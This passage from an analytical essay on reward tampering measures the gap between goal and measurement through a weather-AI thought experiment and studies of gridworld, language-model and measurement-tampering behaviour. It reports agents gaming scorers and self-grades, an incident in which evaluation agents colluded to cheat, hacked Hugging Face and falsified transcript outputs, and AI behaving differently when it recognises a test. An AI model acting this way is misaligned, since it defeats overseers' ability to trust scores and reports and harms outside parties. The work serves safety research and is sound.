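Another of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds contains the kind of manipulation that stays narrow in a small environment. An agent waters tomato plants by walking onto their tiles, and each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out in every time step. The agent's reward depends on the number of tomatoes that look watered, while its hidden performance is the number that are actually watered. One tile has a bucket, and an agent that stands there with the bucket over its head sees every tomato as watered.

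Let G be the share of tomatoes that are watered and M the share that look watered. If the agent starts with all of them watered and goes straight to the bucket, M stays at 100%, while G falls as the plants dry:

| Steps under the bucket | M | Expected G | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 10 | 100% | 74% | 26 |
| 50 | 100% | 22% | 78 |
| 100 | 100% | 5% | 95 |

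The extent is 0% because the definition compares using the bucket with doing nothing, and the tomatoes would have dried out either way. With a large gap and no extent, this is as clear a case of wireheading as the rewritten barometers, and it occurs in a grid world of at most ten by ten tiles. If the definition instead compared using the bucket with continuing to water, the extent would be close to 100%, because most of the tomatoes would end up in a different state.

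Leike and colleagues ask how the agent could know that the bucket isn't an ingenious solution, such as turning on a sprinkler that waters every tomato. The two numbers distinguish the bucket from a real sprinkler, which has no gap and an extent of 100% if all the tomatoes were dry. But calculating these numbers requires knowing which tomatoes are wet, and the agent's reward is the same in both cases. The two learning algorithms that Leike and colleagues tested, A2C and Rainbow, got high rewards but low performance in both the tomato and boat gridworlds.

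Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of these gridworlds to language models from 2025. The prompts showed the grid and the available actions without describing the task or its rewards. These are the average scores for the tomatoes over episodes of 50 steps:

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden performance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 | 9.85 |
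| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 | 7.08 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 | 4.00 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 | 0 |

The best possible hidden performance is about 15, so the model with no gap also watered few tomatoes. The gaps don't show that the other models went to the bucket to get reward, since nobody had told them what earned it.

The boat race shows why G and M need a common unit. GPT-5-mini got stuck in a loop between two tiles, yet its observed reward was 9.43 and its hidden performance was 12.66. The two scores use different scales, so the higher hidden performance doesn't mean that the reward understated the agent's success.

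### When the agent can do very little

An environment can also be simple because few actions are possible. Suppose the weather is calm, and the AI can only do nothing or add 50 hPa to every cell. Instead of barometers, the designers install a dial on the AI's air pump that starts at 1,000 and goes up by 1 for every hectopascal the pump adds. The dial matches the mean pressure after either action, so its gap is zero, and the coarse model M = G predicts both outcomes correctly. But the dial isn't connected to the air, so it would still show 1,000 if the AI did nothing and a hurricane lowered the pressure.

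This is a practical form of the earlier result that two unrelated models can count as abstractions of each other when the allowed interventions are few enough. A low error in a simple environment may mean that the channel is good, or only that nothing happened that could expose a bad one.

Beckers and Halpern describe the allowed interventions as those "we care about", for example those on variables under our control. For reward tampering, the relevant variables are those the agent controls. When the agent gains a new tool, the set of allowed interventions grows, and an error that designers calculated for the old set no longer applies.

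One advantage of simple environments is that designers can sometimes check every possible state. If each of 12 cells can have low, normal or high pressure, there are 531,441 possible atmospheres, and a computer can quickly calculate the gap for all of them. With 1,000 cells there are about 10⁴⁷⁷, which is too many to check. Designers can still find the worst case by algebra when G and M are simple averages, but not for most goals that people care about.

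### When the agent can do almost anything

In a rich environment, by contrast, some possible intervention nearly always breaks the coarse model. Suppose the air pressure and the dial readings can each take any value from 900 to 1,100 hPa, and the AI can set both. The worst-case error is then 200 hPa, with the air at 900 in every cell and every dial reading 1,100. This error is the same whether there are ten barometers, 500, or one in every cell. A worst-case error over everything the AI could conceivably do is therefore correct but useless for comparing channels.

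Averaging over interventions makes the number informative again, because it gives far-fetched actions little weight. But it also removes the protection against an agent that looks for them. Take the earlier example of an agent with 1,000 actions, one of which the channel overstates by 100 hPa. The average gap is 0.1 hPa. Now suppose the agent considers k actions drawn at random, with repeats allowed, and takes the one with the highest reading. If the mismeasured action always has the highest reading, the chance that the agent takes it is

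1 − 0.999ᵏ

| Actions considered | Chance of taking the mismeasured action | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1 hPa |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.5 hPa |
| 1,000 | 63% | 63 hPa |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 99.3 hPa |

Every row has the same channel and the same set of actions. The average error is correct for an agent that considers one action, but it becomes more misleading as the agent searches harder. An intervention distribution therefore describes a particular amount of optimization, so designers who estimate it from a weak agent will underestimate the gap for a strong one.

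Training is a form of search, and Çağatan and Zhao observed a similar change when they trained small language models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the boat race's observed reward. Before training, the models scored close to the minimum on both observed reward and hidden performance. After training, a gap appeared in the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, whose observed reward was about 22 while their hidden performance was about 0. They had learned to go back and forth on one tile instead of completing laps, which would have given a hidden performance of roughly 50. In another gridworld, where a shortcut goes unpunished if no supervisor is present, prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the models from settling on the shortcut but didn't prevent it.

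### Robustness to the weather

In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) take a middle course between considering one fixed set of conditions and considering every conceivable one. They look for an abstraction map whose error stays small in the worst environment within some distance of the one they have data on, where an environment is a probability distribution over the outside conditions. A distance of zero means trusting the data completely, and an unlimited distance means requiring the map to work in all environments.

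In tests with heavily disturbed data, accounting for uncertainty made a large difference on one problem and little on another. For a map from pictures of coloured digits to 64 underlying features, the error was 215 with the distance the theory recommends and 48 with the best distance tested, compared with 22,201 for a similar method that ignored uncertainty. On battery manufacturing data, the corresponding errors were 297 and 268, compared with 320, with standard deviations of about 140 to 170. On the linear problems, the method did slightly worse than the comparison method when the data were undisturbed.

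For reward tampering, however, the method takes the worst case over environments when it should take it over interventions. Felekis and colleagues average over interventions to keep the computation practical. A robust abstraction of the barometer model would therefore protect designers against unusual weather, but not against an AI that chooses to build domes. The probabilistic error of Beckers and colleagues instead averages over contexts and takes the worst intervention. The general definition of error in the same paper allows a worst case over both.

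One could instead treat the AI's changes to the air as part of the environment. The following calculation is original. Measure the size of a change by the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the cells, which is also the distance that Felekis and colleagues use when every state shifts by the same amount. The small domes then have a size of √(10 × 50²), or about 158. With n cells and b barometers that copy their cells exactly, a change of size r can open a gap of at most

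r × √(1/b − 1/n)

For r = 158 and n = 1,000, the limit is 49.7 hPa with ten barometers, so the small domes, at 49.5 hPa, do almost as much damage as any change of their size can. The limit falls to 15 hPa with 100 barometers and 5 hPa with 500. Unlike the worst case over everything, this limit improves when designers install more instruments.

The problem is how to choose r. The designers want the AI to add 50 hPa to all 1,000 cells, which is a change of size 1,581. If they allow changes that large, they also allow the AI to add 500 hPa to each of the ten barometer cells, and the limit on the gap rises to nearly 500 hPa. Any r large enough to allow the intended change also allows much worse domes. The approach is more promising where tampering takes more effort than the task itself, which is not true of most of Armstrong's examples.

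*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) presents another method, for working out how far conclusions from one setting carry over to a different one. For example, doctors may have tested a therapy in a city and want to use it in a rural region where people's ages and the air quality differ. The two settings have the same variables, causal arrows and interventions, and differ only in certain known mechanisms. If no exact map between the settings exists, the method calculates an interval that contains the true effect, provided the mechanisms haven't shifted by more than a stated amount. It can do this even without data from the new setting.

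Designers could apply the same idea when they move from testing an AI to using it. If they assume that the equation linking air to readings may have shifted by up to 10 hPa, then for a mean reading of 1,050, the true mean must lie between 1,040 and 1,060. The method can also use a known direction of change, which made the intervals several times tighter in the published tests. An AI gains from tampering by making readings too high, so the barometer interval narrows to between 1,040 and 1,050.

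These intervals are more useful than a single average, but they require the designers to know which mechanisms could change and by how much. In the published tests, the intervals contained the right answer when the stated shift was as large as the real one. An AI that rewrites the readings can choose a shift of 50 instead of 10. It might also threaten officials who aren't in the causal model, and then the two settings would no longer have the same variables.

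### What an agent can learn from a corrupted reward

All these methods assume something about how the channel can fail. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the agent observes. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows everything would get. If the true rewards and the corruption function could be anything, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

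The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where a state with true reward r instead has true reward 1 − r, and the corruption is adjusted so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent can't distinguish the two worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Over 100 steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 100, so an agent that gets 70 in one gets 30 in the other.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that gets the maximum reward for standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. The robot can't tell from its rewards whether the shower reward is corrupt, or whether the shower really is good and the reward for baking cakes is corrupt. An agent choosing between a bucket and a sprinkler is in the same position.

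Limiting the corruption does not by itself keep an agent from getting stuck in a corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues consider environments in which the agent can reach and stay in any state, good states are plentiful, and only two states are corrupt. An agent that maximizes observed reward can still end up in a corrupt state forever, and so can a more careful agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. With 100 states that might be corrupt, both can lose 0.99 of a possible reward of 1 per step. The careful agent fails because it learns about each state's reward only while in that state, so it never gets evidence that a corrupt state's high reward is false.

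One remedy is to make the agent optimize less. A "quantilising" agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above some threshold. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and good states are plentiful, its regret is at most about 0.06 per step. Randomizing helps because the corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximizing agent prefers. Everitt and colleagues point out that it would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were scattered at random. But the guarantee depends on the share of states that are corrupt, which depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If domes of glass, steel and plastic count as three states instead of one, the corrupt share rises, just as splitting cells changed the extent of the domes.

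The other remedy is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. Suppose there are two states with true rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, but they could also be 0 and 0 if the second state is corrupt, or 1 and 1 if the first is. If the agent can instead observe both rewards from each state, and observes 0 and 1 both times, it knows that these are the true rewards, because otherwise both states would have to be corrupt.

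More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states, in which case a majority vote gives the right answer. The average regret of the agent that uses observed rewards as evidence then shrinks to zero over time.

For the weather AI, this could mean asking the designers about domes before building any, while every barometer still measures the atmosphere accurately. Everitt and colleagues think that careful human evaluations, made while the agent is back in the laboratory, could meet the first condition. Stories about what people value could meet the second, because an agent can hear them in many states. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets neither condition unless there is no corruption.

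A rich environment makes it easier to find such independent sources. But the result assumes that corruption depends on the state the agent is in, as when a sensor fails in the shower. Officials who are afraid of the AI will give false answers whatever state it is in, and weather services that copy a falsified reading add votes for the wrong answer. Seven sources are enough for a reliable majority if the agent can corrupt at most three of them, but not if it can corrupt four.

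## Detecting reward tampering with abstraction error

To calculate the goal-channel gap, designers need the value of G. If they could observe G directly, they would reward the AI for it and wouldn't need barometers. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes the same difficulty for AI systems that choose actions by predicting their outcomes. If the designers can't tell predictions of good outcomes from predictions of corrupted measurements, and corrupting the measurements is easier than producing good outcomes, they may build a powerful system that finds creative ways to corrupt them.

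Designers therefore need a substitute for G. They could install spare instruments, study the AI in a simulator that records G, or disturb parts of the world that supposedly have no effect on the readings.

### Spare barometers

Suppose the designers put 20 spare barometers in randomly chosen cells and leave them out of the reward. (This calculation, like the later ones on the barometer model, is original.) With the small domes, M is 1,050 hPa while the spares read about 1,000, so the manipulation is obvious. If the domes cover 500 of the 1,000 cells, about half the spares will be inside them. The average of the spares then estimates G at about 1,025 hPa, with a typical error of 6 hPa. The share of spares that show a rise estimates the extent at about 50%, with a typical error of 11 percentage points. The designers can therefore estimate both numbers roughly without observing every cell.

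This only works if the AI leaves the spares alone. If it finds them and builds 20 more domes, every barometer reads 1,050 hPa, although the domes cover only 30 cells and the real gap is 48.5 hPa. The AI would have an incentive to do this if the designers lowered the reward whenever the readings differ, because that would create a path in the causal diagram from the spares to the reward. The diagram has no such path now, but the designers presumably want to act on the spares' readings.

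A better defence is to choose new random cells after the AI has acted. If the domes cover a share f of the atmosphere, the chance that all 20 spares land inside them is f²⁰, which is about one in a million for f = 0.5. The AI would have to cover about 97% of the planet for an even chance of escaping detection. The gap would then be 1.7 hPa, because the AI would have done almost all of the intended work. This defence fails if the AI can rewrite the reading of any barometer, wherever the designers put it.

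The spare barometers also have to measure the right thing. If the designers want breathable air and the AI releases CO₂ everywhere, the spares agree with M and don't reveal the 50 hPa gap. The designers would need another kind of instrument, such as an oxygen sensor, to discover that the breathable air hadn't increased.

### Ten systems with known answers

In a simulator, designers can read G from the program's memory. They can also check whether a measure of abstraction error works, because they know which coarse models are correct. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, did this for ten systems, including a gas, a predator-prey population, a gene network, a transformer and the MOS 6502 microprocessor. For each system they wrote a high-level explanation known to be correct, then altered the explanation or the system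 so that the two no longer matched. They used these pairs to test over thirty metrics. On a scale from 0 to 1, a metric was supposed to give a correct explanation at most 0.10 and a wrong one at least 0.15.

Many of the metrics compare only how the two models behave in ordinary operation, how their outputs respond to their inputs, or what information they contain. None of these reliably separated correct explanations from wrong ones. A small example shows why. In the real system, a determines both b and c:

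b = 2a + 1

c = 3a + 2

A wrong explanation might say that b causes c, with c = 1.5b + 0.5. This gives the right value of c whenever b = 2a + 1, because 1.5 × (2a + 1) + 0.5 = 3a + 2. The mistake only appears when somebody sets b directly, which changes c in the explanation but not in the real system. Similarly, an accurate barometer reading and one that someone could falsify look the same until somebody interferes.

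Only causal metrics, which compare the models under interventions, were reliable, and only if they intervened on variables the high-level explanation leaves out. Méloux and colleagues call these variables "unmapped". In one of their experiments, the explanation predicts the final numbers of predators and prey from the initial numbers, but an unmapped resource also affects how many prey survive. In another, the explanation is that an input sets an intermediate variable, which sets the output. The output also switches on whenever two unmapped variables differ, but they never differ in ordinary operation. Metrics that didn't intervene on the unmapped variables detected neither mistake. In the predator and prey experiment, they gave the wrong explanation a score near 0, while metrics that intervened on the resource gave it a score near 1.

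### The Causal Abstraction Error

Méloux and colleagues propose a metric of their own, the Causal Abstraction Error. One version works as follows:

1. Pick some high-level variables at random and set them to random values.
2. Pick a random low-level intervention that has this high-level effect.
3. In some of the trials, also overwrite the unmapped variables with random noise. The high-level model ignores this step, because it assumes that these variables don't matter.
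4. Run both models, and measure the distance between the high-level prediction and the abstracted low-level result.
5. Average the distances over all the trials.

Another version starts from random low-level interventions and translates them upwards. Both versions compare the same two routes as the earlier abstraction errors, but they average over interventions, whereas Beckers and colleagues take the maximum. In six experiments with deliberately subtle mistakes, the Causal Abstraction Error was the only kind of metric that detected the mistakes in all six. Interchange intervention accuracy, a metric developed for neural networks, detected them in two.

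The evidence for disturbing the unmapped variables (step 3) comes mainly from the two small experiments described above. In most of the ten systems, the high-level model leaves out nothing that the test could disturb, so the results are the same with or without step 3. In a different experiment, step 3 made the wrong explanation harder to distinguish from the correct one, because it raised the correct explanation's error.

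About 30 sampled interventions were enough for a stable score in most systems, though the gas needed more. The number needed depends on how often the explanation is wrong. Méloux and colleagues tested this on transformers that rank the items in a list, using an explanation that fails only when the smallest item comes first. With 15 items, that happens in one case out of 15. The number of interventions needed for reliable detection grew in proportion to the length of the list. In general, if an explanation is wrong in a fraction p of cases, a tester needs about 3/p random trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake.

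The gas is the system closest to the barometer model. Méloux and colleagues simulated 128 particles and tested whether the ideal gas law predicts their pressure from volume and temperature. The error was about 0.02 at low density. It rose as they packed the particles more tightly, and approached 1 at about nine times the original density, where the particles interact too strongly for the law to hold. The error is therefore a graded measure of where a coarse model applies. But the simulated gas has no gauge. The simulator computes the pressure from all the particles, as τ_G does for the atmosphere, so the experiment tests a law about G and not the relation between G and M.

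### Testing the barometers

To apply this test to the barometer model, we need a variable that the coarse model leaves out. Suppose each barometer has an adjustment screw, normally set to 0, and shows the pressure of its cell plus the screw's setting. The designers' coarse model contains only G and M, with M = G.

The first test leaves the screws alone. Each trial sets all 1,000 cells to pressures scattered around a randomly chosen mean, with a standard deviation of 8 hPa. The reading differs from the coarse model's prediction by 2.0 hPa on average, so the barometers look excellent. Thirty trials are enough to estimate this average difference to within about 0.3 hPa.

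Suppose the test also turns each screw by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 50 hPa. The average error rises to 12.8 hPa because turning the screws changes the readings without changing the air.

However, if the test overwrites the displayed readings instead of turning the screws, the error is zero, as it was when the AI rewrote them. This is because the coarse model happens to include the readings but not the screws. Designers with a simulator would therefore do better to keep the sampling procedure, including the noise in unmapped variables, but calculate M − G directly after each trial.

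The small domes are harder to find by random sampling, because settings in which all ten barometer cells are at 1,050 hPa while the rest stay near 1,000 almost never come up. A simpler test would raise the pressure in one random cell at a time by 50 hPa. G rises by 0.05 hPa whichever cell it is, while M rises by 5 hPa if the cell has a barometer and otherwise doesn't change. But only 1% of the cells have barometers, so the tester has a 26% chance of hitting one in 30 trials and needs about 300 trials for a 95% chance. Designers who installed the barometers already know where they are, so this test would be more useful for a channel that nobody designed by hand, such as a neural network that has learned to grade answers.

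A positive result also needs interpretation. Anyone with a screwdriver can adjust a barometer, so a test that included every possible adjustment would give a positive result for every real network of instruments. The designers have to decide which unmapped variables the AI could reach. They also have to include those variables in the simulator, because adding noise can't reveal that the AI could threaten officials if the simulator contains no officials.

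*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) shows how to learn a high-level causal model, including its variables, from low-level measurements alone. The method assumes that a few hidden factors carry the influence of the measured variables on one another, and that for each factor, some measured variables affect only that factor and others are affected only by it. In the barometer model, the ten readings affect the reward through their average, so M could be one of the factors. But 990 of the cells affect nothing else in the model, so no factor would represent the average of all 1,000, and the designers would still have to supply G themselves.

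### An agent that searches for mistakes

The systems that Méloux and colleagues tested don't try to get a high score. A gas behaves the same whether or not somebody measures its pressure. But an AI that gets its reward from the barometers looks for the rare failures that barely change an average error. If the channel fails for one action in a million, a tester needs about three million random trials to find the failure with 95% probability. The AI might find it much sooner by reasoning about how barometers work.

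Testers could search too. Méloux and colleagues suggest that future work choose interventions adaptively to find invalid abstractions faster. For reward tampering, designers could train a second AI to maximize M − G in the simulator. If it discovered the small domes, they would know that the gap can be at least 49.5 hPa. But such a search only gives a lower limit on the worst case, and a stronger AI could find a larger gap.

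The AI may also behave differently in the simulator than outside it. Africa and Ting point out that leading language models are getting better at recognizing when someone is evaluating them. An AI that recognized the simulator could leave the barometers alone until it controlled real ones.

Like exactness, a low Causal Abstraction Error means little if the abstraction map is contrived, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. In the barometer case, designers might adjust τ_G until it agrees with M, for example by redefining their goal as "the pressure where we measure it". This would reduce the gap to zero without changing anything in the world.

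### Language models that grade themselves

Experiments with language models provide cases in which researchers can record both G and M. Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. They compared three conditions:

- **Control:** an outside grade determines the reward.
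- **Honest:** the model also grades its own answer, but the reward still comes from the outside grade.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's own grade is the reward.

Each run had 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so a difference between them comes from the link between grade and reward, not from self-grading itself.

Here G is the outside grade and M is the self-grade, both from 0 to 1. The gap is the average difference between them, which Africa and Ting call "grade inflation". On the summaries it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition, so separating the grade from the reward removed only about 40% of the inflation. On the other two tasks, where the right answer is clear, inflation in the Honest condition was close to zero or negative. For the film reviews, it was about 0.20 in the Selfgrade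 condition.

A detector based only on the gap would report tampering in both conditions for the summaries. But models in the Honest condition gained nothing by inflating their grades, so this condition shows what they do when their reward doesn't depend on the channel, the same counterfactual as in the greenhouse example. By that test, 0.37 of the inflation is manipulation and the other 0.55 is ordinary overconfidence. Some of the 0.55 may instead come from errors in G, which is itself a measurement here. The outside grade for summaries was ROUGE, which counts the words that a summary shares with a reference text, so a good summary in different words gets a low grade.

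The extent is easy to determine. It is 0%, because raising the grade of a finished summary doesn't change the summary. But this result adds nothing, because it follows from the design of the experiment. The model produces an answer and a grade in separate steps, so it can set the grade to any value without changing the answer, and no version of the small domes is possible.

Africa and Ting conclude that separating evaluation from reward removes the immediate incentive to wirehead in models of this size. They warn that this separation may not be enough for more capable models, which might inflate their grades to influence whether people deploy them. The designers' decision would then play the same role as their response to the spare barometers, creating a new path from the grade to one of the model's goals.

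### Real and fake diamonds

The self-grading experiments had an outside grade for every answer. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies a harder case, in which the detector never learns G for the examples it has to classify. Each of the four datasets has a "trusted" part, where the measurements always agree with the truth, and an "untrusted" part, where all the measurements may be positive although the truth is negative. The detector has to separate these fake positives from the real ones. Roger and colleagues knew G for every example because they built the datasets, but they used it only to choose and score the detectors.

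| Dataset | G | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that may remove a diamond from a vault | Whether the diamond is still there | Shine, hardness and printed description of the contents | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Whether the money is really in the account | Three checks by an auditor | Several methods beat the baselines but were far from perfect |
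| Instructions for editing a text | Whether a particular condition holds | Three properties of the edited text | The best method beat the baselines by less |
| Short programs | Whether the program is correct | Test cases | No method did better than the baselines |

One of the better methods relies on the idea that failed tampering makes measurements inconsistent. If an AI hacks only one of two cameras, for example, the two videos won't match. Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements, then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to recognize cases with inconsistent measurements. When every measurement was positive, the classifier could often tell successful tampering from real success. The method works less well when measurements are inconsistent for reasons other than tampering. For example, a program with an ordinary bug will pass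 some tests and fail others.

As with the apricot, the gap for the diamond can only be 0 or 1, but for the programs it can fall in between. One function should add two numbers but returns twice the first. It passes both test cases, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. If the goal is correct answers for all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, the function is right for the 100 pairs with equal numbers, out of 10,000. Compared with a function that is always wrong, it changes 1% of what makes up the goal and gets a perfect score, so the extent is 1% and the gap is 99 percentage points, almost exactly as for the small domes. Like the domes, the function leaves the measuring instrument intact and gets the right result where somebody measures, but almost nowhere else.

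Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a more general strategy (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or finding out what an AI knows). The strategy is to find the reason why the AI predicts good readings in cases without tampering, then check whether that reason still applies in each new case. The ten barometers normally agree because they all sit in the same atmosphere, but under the small domes they agree because of the domes. A detector that could identify this difference from the AI's model of the world wouldn't need to observe G, as long as the AI represented the cause.

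This strategy replaces one undefined word with another. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* notes that an "anomalous" mechanism has no generally accepted formal definition, and that finding one may be the biggest part of the problem. An anomalous mechanism also isn't necessarily tampering. The planetary dome, for example, is an anomalous way to raise air pressure, but it does raise it.

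Later results are mixed. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested many detectors on models trained to behave unusually in certain contexts. Some detectors worked very well on particular tasks, but none did on all of them. A follow-up by the research group EleutherAI, *MAD research update 2*, found that detection on tasks other than arithmetic was much worse for Llama 3.1 8B than for Mistral 7B, even though both models had the same training. The normal and unusual contexts were less clearly separated in Llama's internal activations. EleutherAI calls the results discouraging.

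Roger and colleagues used fixed datasets, and none of the models in their benchmarks was trying to avoid detection. They say that future work should test detectors against agents with an incentive to evade them. If designers train an AI against a detector, the detector's output becomes part of the measurement channel.

### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, AI agents targeted a scorer on a much larger scale. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents had to exploit software weaknesses, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents did and why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat,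 and that about 700 joined the attack. In their written reasoning, the agents' most common motive was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. In *AI #195* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's account of a later episode in which agents changed evaluation settings on the company's own computers.

M is the score, but G depends on what the evaluation was for. If it was meant to measure how well the agents can break into software, the attack on Hugging Face was strong evidence of that ability, though the scorer could not count it. If the goal was to solve the assigned tasks by permitted means, an agent that cheated its way to a full score has the largest possible gap between M and G. Tampering with the scorer leaves the tasks unchanged, so its extent is 0%. But some agents weakened the programs they were supposed to exploit, which changes the things the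 goal is about.

Neither number would have given an early warning, because the gap and the extent are both zero while an agent is collecting information about a scorer and has not yet changed the score or the task. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking the platform. The investigators worked out the agents' motives afterwards from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. The transcripts are also a measurement channel, and Greenblatt says that in more than 7% of them agents had deliberately falsified the recorded output of a command, although all the falsifications the investigators saw were tests that were easy to notice.

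As in the strip-mining example, the extent gives no idea of the damage either, because another company's servers were never part of the goal.

### Whether the category is worth isolating

Given these difficulties, designers might prefer to look for large gaps of any kind rather than for wireheading specifically. Rohin Shah raised this kind of objection in 2019 in response to Armstrong's post. He said he would be surprised by a solution that dealt with all wireheading but not with specification gaming in general, because he saw no distinguishing feature it could use. He made an exception for particular kinds with clear features, such as reward tampering, but didn't expect them to be major sources of risk. When a reader asked Armstrong a similar question, the reply was that different failures may need different remedies.

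The spare barometers offer a way to compare these positions. Suppose the designers want breathable air. The small domes and the CO₂ then have almost the same gap, 49.5 and 50 hPa, so the gap doesn't tell the designers what to do about either. The extent does. If all cells have equal weight, the chance that a randomly placed spare lies outside the region the AI has changed is

1 − extent

That is 99% for the small domes and zero for the CO₂. Adding more barometers will therefore expose the domes but not the CO₂. For the CO₂, the designers need a different instrument or a better statement of their goal.

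This also makes an earlier counterexample less damaging. When the AI threatened all 1,000 people into reporting high wellbeing, the extent was 100%, which grouped an obvious case of wireheading with the CO₂ case. That grouping is right as a guide to remedies. Just as installing more barometers wouldn't help in an atmosphere full of CO₂, asking more of the same people wouldn't help, because the AI has threatened all of them.

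The reply is correct that remedies differ, and knowing the extent as well as the gap helps designers see which remedy could work. Shah is still right that no single remedy covers the whole category. Spare barometers catch the small domes, but they don't catch an AI that can rewrite every reading on the planet, even though that AI's extent is smaller still. To choose a remedy, designers need to know how far the AI can reach as well as how much of the goal it has changed.
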